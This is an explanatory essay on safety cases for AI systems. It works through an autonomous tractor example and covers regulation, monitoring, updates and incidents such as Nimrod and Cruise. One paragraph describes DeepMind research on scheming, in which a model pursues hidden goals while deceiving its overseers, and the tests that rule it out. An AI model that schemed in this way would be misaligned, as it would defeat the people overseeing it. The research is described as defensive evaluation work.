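Nobody knows how many extra training pictures count as "reasonable", so developers have to track what each measure achieves and stop when further effort brings little. The benefit of a measure also grows with the number of machines. Removing all the remaining risk to walkers was worth only £226 over ten years for a tractor that just meets the limit, but it is worth £226,000 for 1,000 such tractors. If £50,000 of new pictures would remove half of that risk, the benefit would be £113,000, so the maker should pay for them, even though no single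 farmer could justify the cost. A software improvement, which the maker pays for once, is therefore more likely to be required under ALARP than a camera that every tractor needs.

The weakness of this branch is that engineers have little evidence about which measures work. A maker might stop because its first three ideas achieved nothing, even though a fourth would have halved the misses.

### The tractor's written case

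Starting to write the case exposes an error in the maker's plan. Its shortened test plan allowed the detector to miss 1 person in 600 beside tall crops and 1 in 2,000 elsewhere. That would use about 96% of the risk limit on missed people and leave almost nothing for stones from the blades or for operation in fog. The maker therefore tightens the requirement beside the crops to 1 in 1,200, which brings the rate of joint misses down to

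0.02 × 1/1,200 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 1/2,000 × 0.0006 ≈ 0.00000063,

or 63% of what the whole limit allows. The price is 1,800 more staged encounters.

Suppose the maker has since retrained the detector, improved the way the scanners filter out plant stems, and tested both. In outline, the case might read:

- Claim 1: The tractor is acceptably safe for walkers while it mows this field.
  - Context: Daylight, no fog or snow, grass below knee height, at most 8 km/h and at most 4 km/h near the footpath.
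  - Strategy: Argue separately about the numerical limit and about reasonable measures.
  - Claim 1.1: The most exposed walker's risk of death is at most 1 in a million a year.
    - Assumption A1: This walker steps into the tractor's path at most ten times a year, so the limit is 1 death in 10 million encounters.
    - Strategy: Give each hazard a share of the limit.
    - Claim 1.1.1: Missed people use at most 70% of the limit, or 7 joint misses in 10 million encounters.
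      - Assumption A2: One in ten of the people whom both protections miss will die.
      - Assumption A3: At most one encounter in 50 happens beside tall crops.
      - Claim 1.1.1a: The detector misses at most 1 person in 1,200 beside tall crops and 1 in 2,000 elsewhere.
        - Evidence E1: It missed nobody in 3,600 staged encounters beside the crops and 6,000 elsewhere (95% confidence for each rate).
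        - Evidence E2: An independent check found none of the test recordings in the training data.
      - Claim 1.1.1b: When the detector misses someone, the stop device fails at most once in 50 times beside tall crops and 6 times in 10,000 elsewhere.
        - Evidence E3: The stop device has its own scanners, power supply and relay, and shares no software with the detector.
        - Evidence E4: It stopped the tractor for all 150 people whom the previous detector missed beside tall crops.
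        - Evidence E5: It worked in 5,000 trials with dummies elsewhere in the field.
    - Claim 1.1.2: Stones from the blades use at most 20% of the limit.
      - Evidence E6: Tests of the blade guard.
    - Claim 1.1.3: Operation outside the design domain uses at most 10% of the limit.
      - Undeveloped: The maker has not yet tested whether the tractor recognises fog and stops.
  - Claim 1.2: The maker has taken every reasonably practicable measure to reduce the risk further.
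    - Evidence E7: A list of the measures it considered, with the cost, benefit and decision for each.
- Claim 2: The tractor kills at most one sheep a year and alerts the farmer whenever it hits one.
  - Undeveloped: The maker has measured how often the detector misses people, but not sheep or lambs.
- Remaining doubts
  - D1: The actors knew that the tractor was coming and may have been easier to detect than real walkers.
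  - D2: The retrained detector may miss different people from the previous one, so E4 may no longer apply.
  - D3: A2 is an estimate, and small children and frail people may be more likely to die.

Sheep have a separate top claim because the maker decided that fewer sheep deaths must not offset a higher risk to walkers. The tractor isn't ready for admission because two branches are undeveloped, and readers can see this in the outline.

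### Recording doubts

A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false or its support might fail. Searching for defeaters is central to Assurance 2.0, a stricter form of assurance case that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They had found that ordinary cases worked poorly for machine learning, and they wanted a plain-language explanation with strict logic behind it.

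As far as possible, each step in an Assurance 2.0 case should be deductive: if the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be true. For example, "the detector rarely misses anyone" and "the stop device rarely fails" don't together prove that joint misses are rare, because both could fail beside the same crops. To make the step deductive, the maker has to claim that the stop device works when the detector has missed someone, which is why claim 1.1.1b is worded that way.

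*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) distinguishes rebutting from undercutting defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a video of the detector missing a child twice in one afternoon. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for the claim without showing that it is false, such as the discovery that all the actors wore orange jackets. Because people tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, the method also encourages them to write counter-cases. For example, one of the maker's engineers could spend a week arguing that the tractor is dangerous.

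The maker can refute a defeater, change the tractor or the case to deal with it, or accept it as a residual doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives the example of a claim that monitoring detects every new cyber attack within a day. If the only remaining doubt is whether some attacks take slightly longer to detect, the assessor may treat it as minor and ignore it. But Assurance 2.0 doesn't set a threshold for how strong evidence must be, so its users have to choose and defend one.

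D3 is a serious doubt for the tractor. If one in five of the missed people died instead of one in ten, those deaths alone would use about 125% of the whole limit. The maker shouldn't simply accept the doubt, but could lower the tractor's speed near the path or fit a padded bumper.

### Putting a number on confidence

A single figure for confidence in the whole case would be convenient for whoever has to approve it, and one simple way to produce it is to count defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that a "Baconian probability" of 17|20 means that the writers have resolved 17 of the 20 defeaters they found. Nobody has defined how much confidence each resolved defeater adds, and the three unresolved ones could be minor or could include D3. The maker could also raise the score to 27|30 by adding ten trivial defeaters and resolving them all.

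Another method gives each sub-claim a probability and combines them. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure of each of ten sub-claims, and the top claim depends on all of them. If the doubts are independent, confidence in the top claim is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the doubts all have the same cause, such as an untrustworthy test team, confidence could be as high as 95%. If no two sub-claims could be wrong together, it would be 50%. The assessor seldom knows which case applies, so they can learn little about the tractor from the result.

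Numbers work better for single pieces of evidence. Assurance 2.0 includes "confirmation measures", which express how strongly evidence supports a claim. One such measure compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. A detector with a tenth of the permitted miss rate beside the crops would have about a 74% chance of getting through 3,600 encounters without a miss. A detector exactly at the permitted rate would have about a 5% chance, so that result is about 15 times as likely with the better detector.

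Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no single measurement can express confidence in a whole case. A list of the remaining doubts, with the effect each would have on the risk, is more useful to an assessor than a percentage. Here the list shows that D3 could push the risk over the limit, which neither 17|20 nor 60% would reveal.

### Common faults

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that many assurance cases compare a system with a baseline without specifying how safe the baseline is, or cite tests without specifying how independent or recent they are. Readers don't need to be experts in machine learning to spot these faults and several others.

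- Circular claims. The sign is a sub-claim that only someone who already accepts the top claim would believe. Lee and colleagues include a sample argument that a system is safe because it follows the company's safety framework, and no system that follows the framework poses an unacceptable risk. The second statement needs at least as much proof as the conclusion.
- Evidence that doesn't match the claim. The sign is a difference in unit, conditions or version. A 99% success rate per picture doesn't support a claim about encounters, and a test of last year's detector doesn't support a claim about this year's.
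- Assumptions that nobody checks. The sign is an assumption with no measurement, date or responsible person beside it. The maker could check A1 with a counter on the stile. At most a tenth of the studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed connect claims to monitoring in service.
- A case written after the design is finished. The sign is that the case has never changed the product. If the tractor's maker had started writing after its tests, it would have discovered too late that missed people used up nearly the whole limit. The worst-known example is the RAF's Nimrod, a patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people who compiled its safety case had assumed that the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades, and had treated the case as paperwork.

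## Reviewing the case and deciding on admission

The tractor's maker has listed three doubts about its own case, but somebody else should judge whether the case is good enough, because the maker wants to sell tractors. Few laws describe in detail how to do this. The UN's forum on vehicle standards set out one of the fullest procedures in its rules for automated cars, adopted on 24 June 2026.

### Two versions of the UN rules

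The forum adopted much the same technical requirements under two treaties. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea, and Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. Both regulations cover systems that do all the driving within their design domain, even if they sometimes hand control back to a person. *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a post on the law firm blog Inside Global Tech, explains how the legal effects of the two regulations differ.

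| | UN Regulation 185 | Global Technical Regulation 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal effect | Binding on the countries that apply it | A template that each country may turn into national law |
| Who reviews the safety case | The approval authority of one country | An assessor designated under national rules |
| Effect abroad | Other countries that apply the regulation recognise the approval | None |
| Status in early December 2026 | Not yet in force | Established, but dependent on national rules |

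Under a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, members have six months to object to Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth of them do so, it takes effect at the end of January 2027. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the rules to enter into force within about a month, which was too early for Regulation 185.

Mutual recognition makes other countries depend heavily on the first authority's review. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a database entry with meeting reports, records that Switzerland asked whether the rules on an authority's competence also apply to countries that merely receive an approval. The British representative answered that they apply only to the country that grants it. A weak review in one country could therefore let a car into all the others.

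The global version leaves more to each government. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that members of the 1998 agreement are expected to start the process of adopting all or part of it, and that a country that finds it can't must explain why in writing. China has told the UN working party that its national regulation builds on the draft and adds detail. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), another law firm's post, says the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations. In July, NHTSA instead began consulting on voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on safety cases.

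Assessors will also have to start work with unfinished guidance. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) describes a table that sets the legal text beside explanations and examples. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the forum received a revised version in November 2026 and could adopt it in March 2027.

### From audit to decision

The authority first audits the maker's safety management system, the processes it uses to control risk from development until the last car is retired. It needs to trust these processes because the maker will keep changing the software after approval. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American car industry's association, complained that the January draft of the global version did not specify auditors' qualifications or how often audits must take place.

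The authority then examines how the maker tests its cars on tracks, on roads and in simulation. The draft extended this examination to the qualifications of individual simulator staff. The Alliance would rather have assessors check whether the simulator's results are credible. That seems right, because a well-qualified engineer can still build a simulator that leaves out dew on the lens.

The draft required an independent review of the safety case but did not specify whether the reviewer had to come from outside the company. The Alliance wants to allow in-house reviewers who are organisationally separate from the developers, as ISO 26262 does. Under IEC 61508, how independent the reviewer must be depends on the stakes, and SIL 4 calls for a separate organisation. In-house reviewers know the product better, but criticising it could hurt their careers. The Federal Aviation Administration had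 delegated much of its checking of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees, and a congressional investigation found in 2020 that some of them had failed to pass on safety concerns.

Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, warns that without independent assessment safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The Alliance replies that no country has the technical capacity to assess them as deeply as the draft envisaged, and that the draft set no deadline for a decision and included no way to appeal. Both may be right, because an authority that lacks the staff to challenge a case will either delay good cars or approve cars it doesn't understand.

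Finally, the authority may run confirmatory tests. Under a European Commission proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the assessor chooses scenarios using the design domain and the safety case, and may test inside the domain, at its edge or beyond it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE proposed in April that assessors could also identify situations the maker's evidence doesn't cover and ask for more tests.

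These tests can't repeat the maker's whole programme. Suppose an assessor stages 60 encounters with the tractor beside tall crops. If the detector misses 1 person in 1,200 there, as the maker claims, the assessor has only about a 5% chance of seeing a miss. If the true rate is still 1 in 40, the chance is about 78%. Sixty encounters are far too few to confirm the claimed rate, but they would probably reveal an error that large.

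The authority must decide largely by judgement. Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on tests with pass/fail criteria. Some of the assessment provisions are also unfinished. In September 2026, a British paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs identified requirements in Regulation 185 with no assessment provision, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. Japan has also raised concerns about "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision-making. According to GlobalAutoRegs, these concerns include the difficulty of reproducing such a system's behaviour and of finding the cause of an accident.

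### "Free from unreasonable risk"

Under the UN rules, an automated driving system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. The rules do not quantify either requirement. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues argue in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) that engineers, regulators, lawyers and the public need common notions of safety and risk to communicate, but existing definitions differ. Under ISO 26262, a risk is unreasonable if people would judge it unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". The EU's 2022 rules on fully automated vehicles instead compare the risk with that of manually driven vehicles in similar service.

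The EU rules also suggest a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Britain averages one road death per 206 million miles, or about one per 7 million hours if traffic averages 30 mph, so the EU limit would allow about a third fewer deaths per hour. A manufacturer could design to a figure like this, although it is only indicative.

Under Regulation 185, the approval authority decides which risks are unreasonable before the car goes on sale. In the United States, this question usually arises after sale, when NHTSA investigates a defect, and the courts have final authority. In 1977 an appeals court agreed with NHTSA that steering parts prone to breaking in old Cadillacs posed an unreasonable risk, although General Motors argued that they mostly broke at low speed.

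GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises SAE's attempt to clarify "unreasonable risk". A performance problem would count as an unreasonable risk only if its frequency and severity presented an unreasonable risk within the declared design domain. This definition is circular, although it does identify frequency and severity as factors to assess. Read literally, it would also exclude a car that keeps driving into fog it was not designed to handle.

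The Alliance prefers "unreasonable risk" to the comparison with a careful driver, because nobody can yet measure a system against a careful driver. It also objects to the draft's unconditional requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", since sensors get blocked and cars need distance to stop. Consumer Reports wants stricter oversight than the Alliance does, but it also asks for objective criteria. Since both the industry and its critics find the standard too vague, an assessor will probably have trouble applying it.

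Whose risk the assessor considers also matters. In May 2026 Sentient Futures, a group concerned with AI and animals, proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user". According to the meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question. A maker may therefore have to ensure that its car recognises dogs but not have to count a dog's death as a harm.

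### Questions for the tractor's maker

An assessor who reads the tractor's case might start with the limit. The maker recorded it, with reasons, before testing the detector, so the limit itself holds up well. The calculation beneath it does not. It assumes that one encounter in 50 happens beside tall crops, which is an average for all walkers, while the villager with the dog may follow the crops every day. If one in five of this villager's encounters happens there, the rate of joint misses is

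0.2 × 1/1,200 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 1/2,000 × 0.0006 ≈ 0.0000036,

or more than three times what the whole limit allows. The sub-claim about missed people fails once more than about 1 in 40 of the villager's encounters happen beside the crops.

The list of hazards also leaves out sliding. On wet grass, the tractor could slide down the hillside onto the footpath with its brakes locked, and neither the detector nor the stop device would prevent that. The three hazards in the case already take up the whole limit, so there is no room for another. The assessor should ask for the hazard analysis and find out whether anyone considered sliding.

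Some of the evidence doesn't match its claim. The maker claims that in the open field the stop device fails at most 6 times in 10,000 when the detector has already missed someone. Its evidence is 5,000 trials with dummies, which it counted whether or not the detector had missed the dummy. A hollow in the ground could hide a person from both the camera and the scanner, and random placement would seldom put a dummy there. The maker had already learned that crops could defeat both protections but didn't look for similar causes elsewhere.

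The assessor should also ask who searched for faults, whether that person could have delayed the launch, and what changed because of the search. If nothing changed, the search was probably a formality. American makers have a particular reason to keep the search short. The Alliance worries that lawyers could obtain safety cases in civil suits and use a company's internal analysis as an admission. Legal protection for recorded doubts might lead makers to write more honest cases, but would also make it harder for victims to prove what the company knew.

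The assessor would have to refuse the unfinished case for now, but a later approval could carry conditions. If the farmer had to keep tall crops well back from the path, so that no encounters happened beside them, joint misses would fall to

1/2,000 × 0.0006 = 0.0000003,

or 30% of what the limit allows. That would leave room for the sliding hazard, and anyone could check the condition by looking at the field.

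### The Nimrod Review

Before the fire on an RAF Nimrod aircraft in 2006, BAE Systems did most of the work on the Nimrod's safety case, a Ministry of Defence team managed it, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. In his official review, published in 2009, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that fuel had most likely escaped and ignited on a hot-air duct, a danger built into the design decades earlier. The safety case had been the best chance to notice this danger, and Haddon-Cave called the case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

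BAE Systems presented the work to its customer as complete without making clear that it had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". The ministry's team failed to check the work properly. QinetiQ, which was supposed to review the case independently, supported the sign-off without having read the company's reports.

People who assume that an aircraft is "safe anyway", as Haddon-Cave put it, look for documents that support this belief, and an old aircraft has many of them. He also criticised safety cases that consultants wrote without involving the people who flew and repaired the aircraft, and audits that checked the process but not the content. He wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, with in-house authors and plain language, and suggested calling them "risk cases" so that their authors would set out to find risks.

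### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that confirmation bias can affect any safety case, not only badly written ones. People told to show that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is, and reviewers who read a well-organised argument for safety are prone to the same bias. In hazard analysis, engineers instead look for ways the system could kill someone. Leveson also objects to probabilistic arguments because they tend to leave out what engineers can't easily quantify, such as software design errors and bad management.

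Defenders of safety cases reply that bias affects every method. An engineer checking off a standard's requirements also wants to finish, and a written argument at least gives critics something specific to attack. Standards also contain arguments but seldom state them. Michael Holloway of NASA had to reconstruct the reasoning behind DO-178C because nobody had written it down. Assurance 2.0, with its defeaters and counter-cases, is partly an attempt to answer Leveson's objection. It can work only if somebody has the time and authority to pursue the doubts, and nobody did for the Nimrod safety case.

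Sujan and colleagues found little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Serious oil and gas leaks on British offshore platforms became less common after safety cases became compulsory there in the 1990s. But the Piper Alpha disaster also led companies to fit new shutdown valves and tighten their control of maintenance work, and no similar group of platforms went without safety cases for comparison. In a 2017 study for NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 sources, interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners and identified seven claimed benefits of assurance cases, but interviews and published opinion can't show how many accidents a method prevented.

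The evidence that real cases contain bad reasoning is better. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) examined three published safety arguments, two about European air traffic and one about storing nuclear waste in Swiss clay, and found fallacies in all of them. This supports Leveson's worry about authors, but it also supports the defenders, since the researchers could find the fallacies only because someone had written the arguments down.

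Leveson's preferred methods are also hard to prove effective. She points to SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which began after the *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. The Navy has never lost a submarine certified under it, but the programme also has strict audits, trained crews and a single customer with a great deal of money, and nobody can tell how much each contributed. It seems most reasonable to keep the written case and have a separate team, with its own budget, try to prove it wrong.

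### Models without a defined use

The assessor's questions are much harder to answer for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The tractor mows one field, so its maker can list the people and objects it might hit. A language model may help with homework in one conversation and with a drug dose, a power station's software or a poison in the next. Without a defined use, the range of hazards has no clear limit, so an assessor can't check whether a list of them is complete. There is also no equivalent of 30,000 encounters in natural proportions, because nobody knows the proportions.

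Developers have mostly responded by setting capability thresholds instead of risk limits. A threshold is a capability a model might develop, such as substantially helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. If tests show that a model has reached the threshold, or can't rule it out, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached such a threshold.

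The developers' main reason is that they can test a capability before release, whereas estimates of the resulting harm are mostly guesswork. Suppose ten people a year try to make such a weapon, the model raises each one's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, and a success kills 10,000. The expected toll is

10 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 100 deaths a year.

With one attempt a year and an increase of 0.01 points, the figure is 1 death a year. Nobody has the data to choose between these figures, and publishing either one might imply that the developer knows more than it does. A threshold also makes it clear to engineers when they must act. Detailed test results could help attackers, so developers have a reason to publish less than a carmaker would show its approval authority.

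These are good reasons for using thresholds, but they don't justify where a particular threshold is set. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a compromise in which companies define how much risk they would accept, use that to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on those thresholds. An assessor could then at least challenge the link between the accepted risk and the capability thresholds. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers to define criteria for acceptable risk, but it lets them write the criteria themselves and state them in terms of capabilities.

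Some developers have also begun to write safety cases. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind researchers outlined one for scheming, in which a model pursues hidden goals while deceiving the people who oversee it. They argued that a model that fails 16 tests of the skills needed for scheming is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming. The models they tested, from early 2025 and before, showed no concerning level of those skills.

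Phuong and colleagues name a specific danger and connect it to tests that others can repeat. But "almost certainly" and "severe harm" don't define a risk limit, and the argument covers only one of many hazards. The argument also depends on the model lacking certain skills, so each more capable model may invalidate it. If that happens, the developer has to argue from safeguards or from the model's good behaviour, both of which are harder to test than a missing skill.

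A company that builds a general-purpose model into a product for one purpose is in a better position, because it can list the hazards of that purpose. The tractor's maker could base its detector on a general vision model and stage the same 9,600 encounters beside the crops and in the open field. It would need a contract that bars the model's developer from changing the model without notice, since the test results apply only to the version tested.

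## After admission: monitoring, updates and withdrawal

Suppose the tractor's maker has closed the gaps in its case, and an assessor has admitted the tractor on condition that farmers keep tall crops well back from the footpath. The case still only predicts, from staged encounters, how the tractor will behave towards real walkers in fields the maker has never seen. The actors in those encounters knew the tractor was coming, a camera bracket may work loose after two winters, and a farmer may ignore the condition about crops. Only data from working tractors can show whether the prediction is correct.

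### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to one claim in the safety case. UL 4600 requires makers of autonomous products to use such indicators. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, exclude any measurement that lacks a threshold or supports no safety claim. A measurement of how smoothly a car takes corners, for example, would not qualify if it affected only comfort. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, distinguish lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened, from leading indicators, which warn of harm before it happens. UL 4600 doesn't allow a maker to rely on lagging indicators alone.

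The tractor's maker could use the three indicators below. The figures assume 1,000 tractors that each have 100 encounters a year, and a farmer who holds a dummy leg in front of the scanner on each of 60 mowing days.

| Indicator | Permitted rate | Expected in a year at that rate | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stop device brakes for a person whom the detector never marked | 1 in 2,000 encounters | 50 | 63 |
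| The stop device fails the daily check | 6 in 10,000 checks | 36 | 47 |
| Neither protection reacts to a person in the tractor's path | 3 in 10 million encounters | 0.03 | 1 |

Each trigger is the lowest count that a fleet exactly at its permitted rate would reach in fewer than one year in twenty. If only the first count reaches its trigger, the claim about the detector is in doubt. If only the second does, the fault lies in the scanners, relay or brakes. If only the third does, this suggests that both devices work as well as claimed but fail in the same places, so the argument for their independence is wrong.

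One tractor would produce a detector miss once in 20 years, so a farmer would not notice if the rate doubled. With 1,000 tractors, a doubled rate would reach the trigger in seven or eight months. With 20 tractors, the maker would expect one miss a year and set the trigger at four, and a doubled rate would have about a 14% chance of reaching it within a year. Monitoring is therefore weakest when a product is new and few are in use, which is also when its maker knows least about it. Joint misses are too rare to monitor by counting, even with 1,000 tractors. If they became ten times as frequent, the maker would have only about a 26% chance of seeing one in a year.

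Under Koopman and Kane's definition, a breach means the claim is false. This definition is too strong for counts of rare events, because chance alone will sometimes produce a breach. They acknowledge the problem in a note. If a safety case allows one incident per 100 million kilometres, a single incident may be the permitted one, so engineers have to look at the whole fleet's history. A joint miss in the tractor's first year wouldn't prove the claim false, but it would be a good reason to stop and investigate.

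Indicators can also miss a problem. If both devices fail to detect a pedestrian who then steps aside, nobody records the failure. Ratiu and colleagues suggest monitoring the indicators themselves, for instance by looking for accidents that no lower-level indicator warned of.

Near misses would supply more data. GlobalAutoRegs summarises research that the European Commission presented in October 2026, using records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead ranked a crash as riskier than normal driving about 88% of the time. This measure is useful for comparing fleets but poor for judging single events. If a threshold wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary ten-second stretches, it would produce three to four false alarms an hour.

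### Reporting duties

The UN rules on automated driving require manufacturers to report "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The guidance has templates for short-term and periodic reports, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Reportable occurrences include collisions, maintenance problems, and failure to reach a "mitigated risk condition", such as a stop at the roadside, when one is necessary. But SAE pointed out in April 2026 that if the car does stop, manufacturers needn't report that it stopped in an unsafe place or had conflicts on the way there (the proposal is on GlobalAutoRegs).

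The rules tie some reporting thresholds to whether the vehicle's crash recorder triggers. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, explain that ordinary recorders typically save data only when a crash is severe enough to deploy the air bags, so they may miss a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. Automated cars will therefore carry an additional recorder that covers such collisions. Industry bodies told the UN group that lorry recorders, by contrast, trigger too easily under sudden braking for this to be a reliable sign of a crash (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

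Countries that recognise another country's approval also need to hear about incidents. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a proposal for the older UN rule on automated lane keeping, under which the approving authority would upload each critical incident report to a shared database within 14 days.

The United States has more specific deadlines. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) sets out the current order, which applies to companies that NHTSA has named. They must report a crash within five days if the automated car hits a pedestrian or cyclist, someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag deploys, or a vehicle needs towing. They must report lesser crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated car struck something rather than being struck.

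NHTSA refused to add near misses to its crash-reporting order because of the extra work for companies. The order covers only incidents with an impact, so it would not have covered the Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses in 2025. NHTSA describes the order as an early warning of defects, and the reports aren't designed to produce comparable crash rates. NHTSA plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

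Britain's transport minister must publish a yearly report on the self-driving fleet, but the report will have the same shortage of data that led the Department for Transport to reject a numerical standard. At the average rate for British drivers, a thousand cars driving 30,000 miles each would be involved in only about 12 casualties a year. If the report showed ten, the cars could be safer than average drivers or somewhat more dangerous. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Safety Monitoring Framework*, a proposal from a British transport research company, would have companies report immediately when somebody gets hurt or when an event invalidates their safety case.

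The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect performance data under a written monitoring plan. They must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 if someone has died, and within two if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' briefing *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, authorities may order measures, including a recall, within seven days of receiving the report. Providers must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the investigation. A provider that updates its system nightly should therefore keep a copy of each old version, because an update that fixes the fault may also overwrite the evidence.

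Aviation has a stricter reporting deadline. A company that holds an aircraft's design approval must report a potentially unsafe condition to EASA within 72 hours, even if it is still investigating.

### Drift

An unchanged model can become less safe when the world changes, which engineers call drift. In data drift, the inputs change, as when walkers wear heavy coats in winter. In concept drift, the right answer for a given input changes. For example, if farmers put up scarecrows, an upright figure in a coat is no longer always a person.

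Suppose one farmer ignores the condition of approval and sows maize right up to the footpath, so that one encounter in ten happens beside tall plants. With the miss rates from the safety case, the rate of joint misses in that field is

0.1 × 1/1,200 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 1/2,000 × 0.0006 ≈ 0.0000019,

or almost twice the whole risk limit. The detector is no worse than before, and one field among 1,000 hardly affects the fleet's counts, so none of the three indicators would reveal the danger. The maker has to monitor the condition directly, for instance by having the tractor measure plant height beside the path and refuse to mow when it is too great.

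*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) recommends continuously comparing a system's inputs and outputs with those seen in training. This can raise an alarm long before anyone is hurt, but the alarm shows only that conditions have changed. The detector may still work well on people in heavy coats, and the maker must run new tests to find out. The paper also finds that guidance for the period after certification remains vague and leaves much to developers and operators.

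### Updates and change control plans

The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the model, but the approval may then no longer hold. Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is either a change that affects compliance and that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment, or any change to the system's intended purpose. The UN rules are less settled. A working group that first meets on 7 December 2026 is due to consider system updates and has until January 2029 to propose amendments. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands has suggested auditing how a company manages its AI so that authorities don't have to re-approve each new model.

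The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed answer, the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer submits this three-part plan with its application for the device. The first part describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each new version, including the results that version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might interact. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release any update that follows it without submitting a new application. A change outside the plan normally needs a new application if it could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness.

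An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020 together with such a plan. The software tells users how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart. In a trial, eight nurses without ultrasound experience used it to scan 240 patients, and cardiologists could judge the size of the left ventricle in 98.8% of patients and of the right ventricle in 92.5%. Later versions can be compared with these figures. A version that raised the first figure but lowered the second might have a better average while making disease in the right ventricle harder to find, so a good plan sets a minimum for each.

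A similar plan for the tractor might allow retraining with new pictures from the same camera, but not a new camera or a higher speed. The new detector would have to miss nobody in the 6,000 recorded open-field encounters and do no worse than the old one on children, sheep and people lying down. Repeated attempts weaken this test. A detector that misses people at exactly the permitted rate has a 5% chance of passing. If the maker tries 20 such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh encounters after each failure.

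Much of the other evidence still holds after retraining, because the hazard analysis, the tests of the blade guard and the stop device's own failure records don't depend on the detector. The evidence that the two devices don't fail together does depend on it, because a new detector may miss different people. UL 4600 also requires makers to link indicator data to the version that produced it, so the count of misses has to start again. The maker could release the update to 50 tractors first. If the new detector missed 1 person in 40, those tractors would record about ten misses a month, and the maker would quickly notice. If it missed people at twice the permitted rate, they would record only about five misses in a year, too few to distinguish from chance.

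### The Cruise case

On the night of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman at a junction in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. The car was designed to pull out of traffic after a side collision, so it drove on for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph with the woman underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

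Cruise's public statement said that its car had "braked aggressively" and left out the dragging. The next day, its staff met city, state and federal officials and tried to show them the full video, but a poor internet connection probably kept some of them from seeing it properly. Nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees knew of it. The company's first written reports to NHTSA omitted it too.

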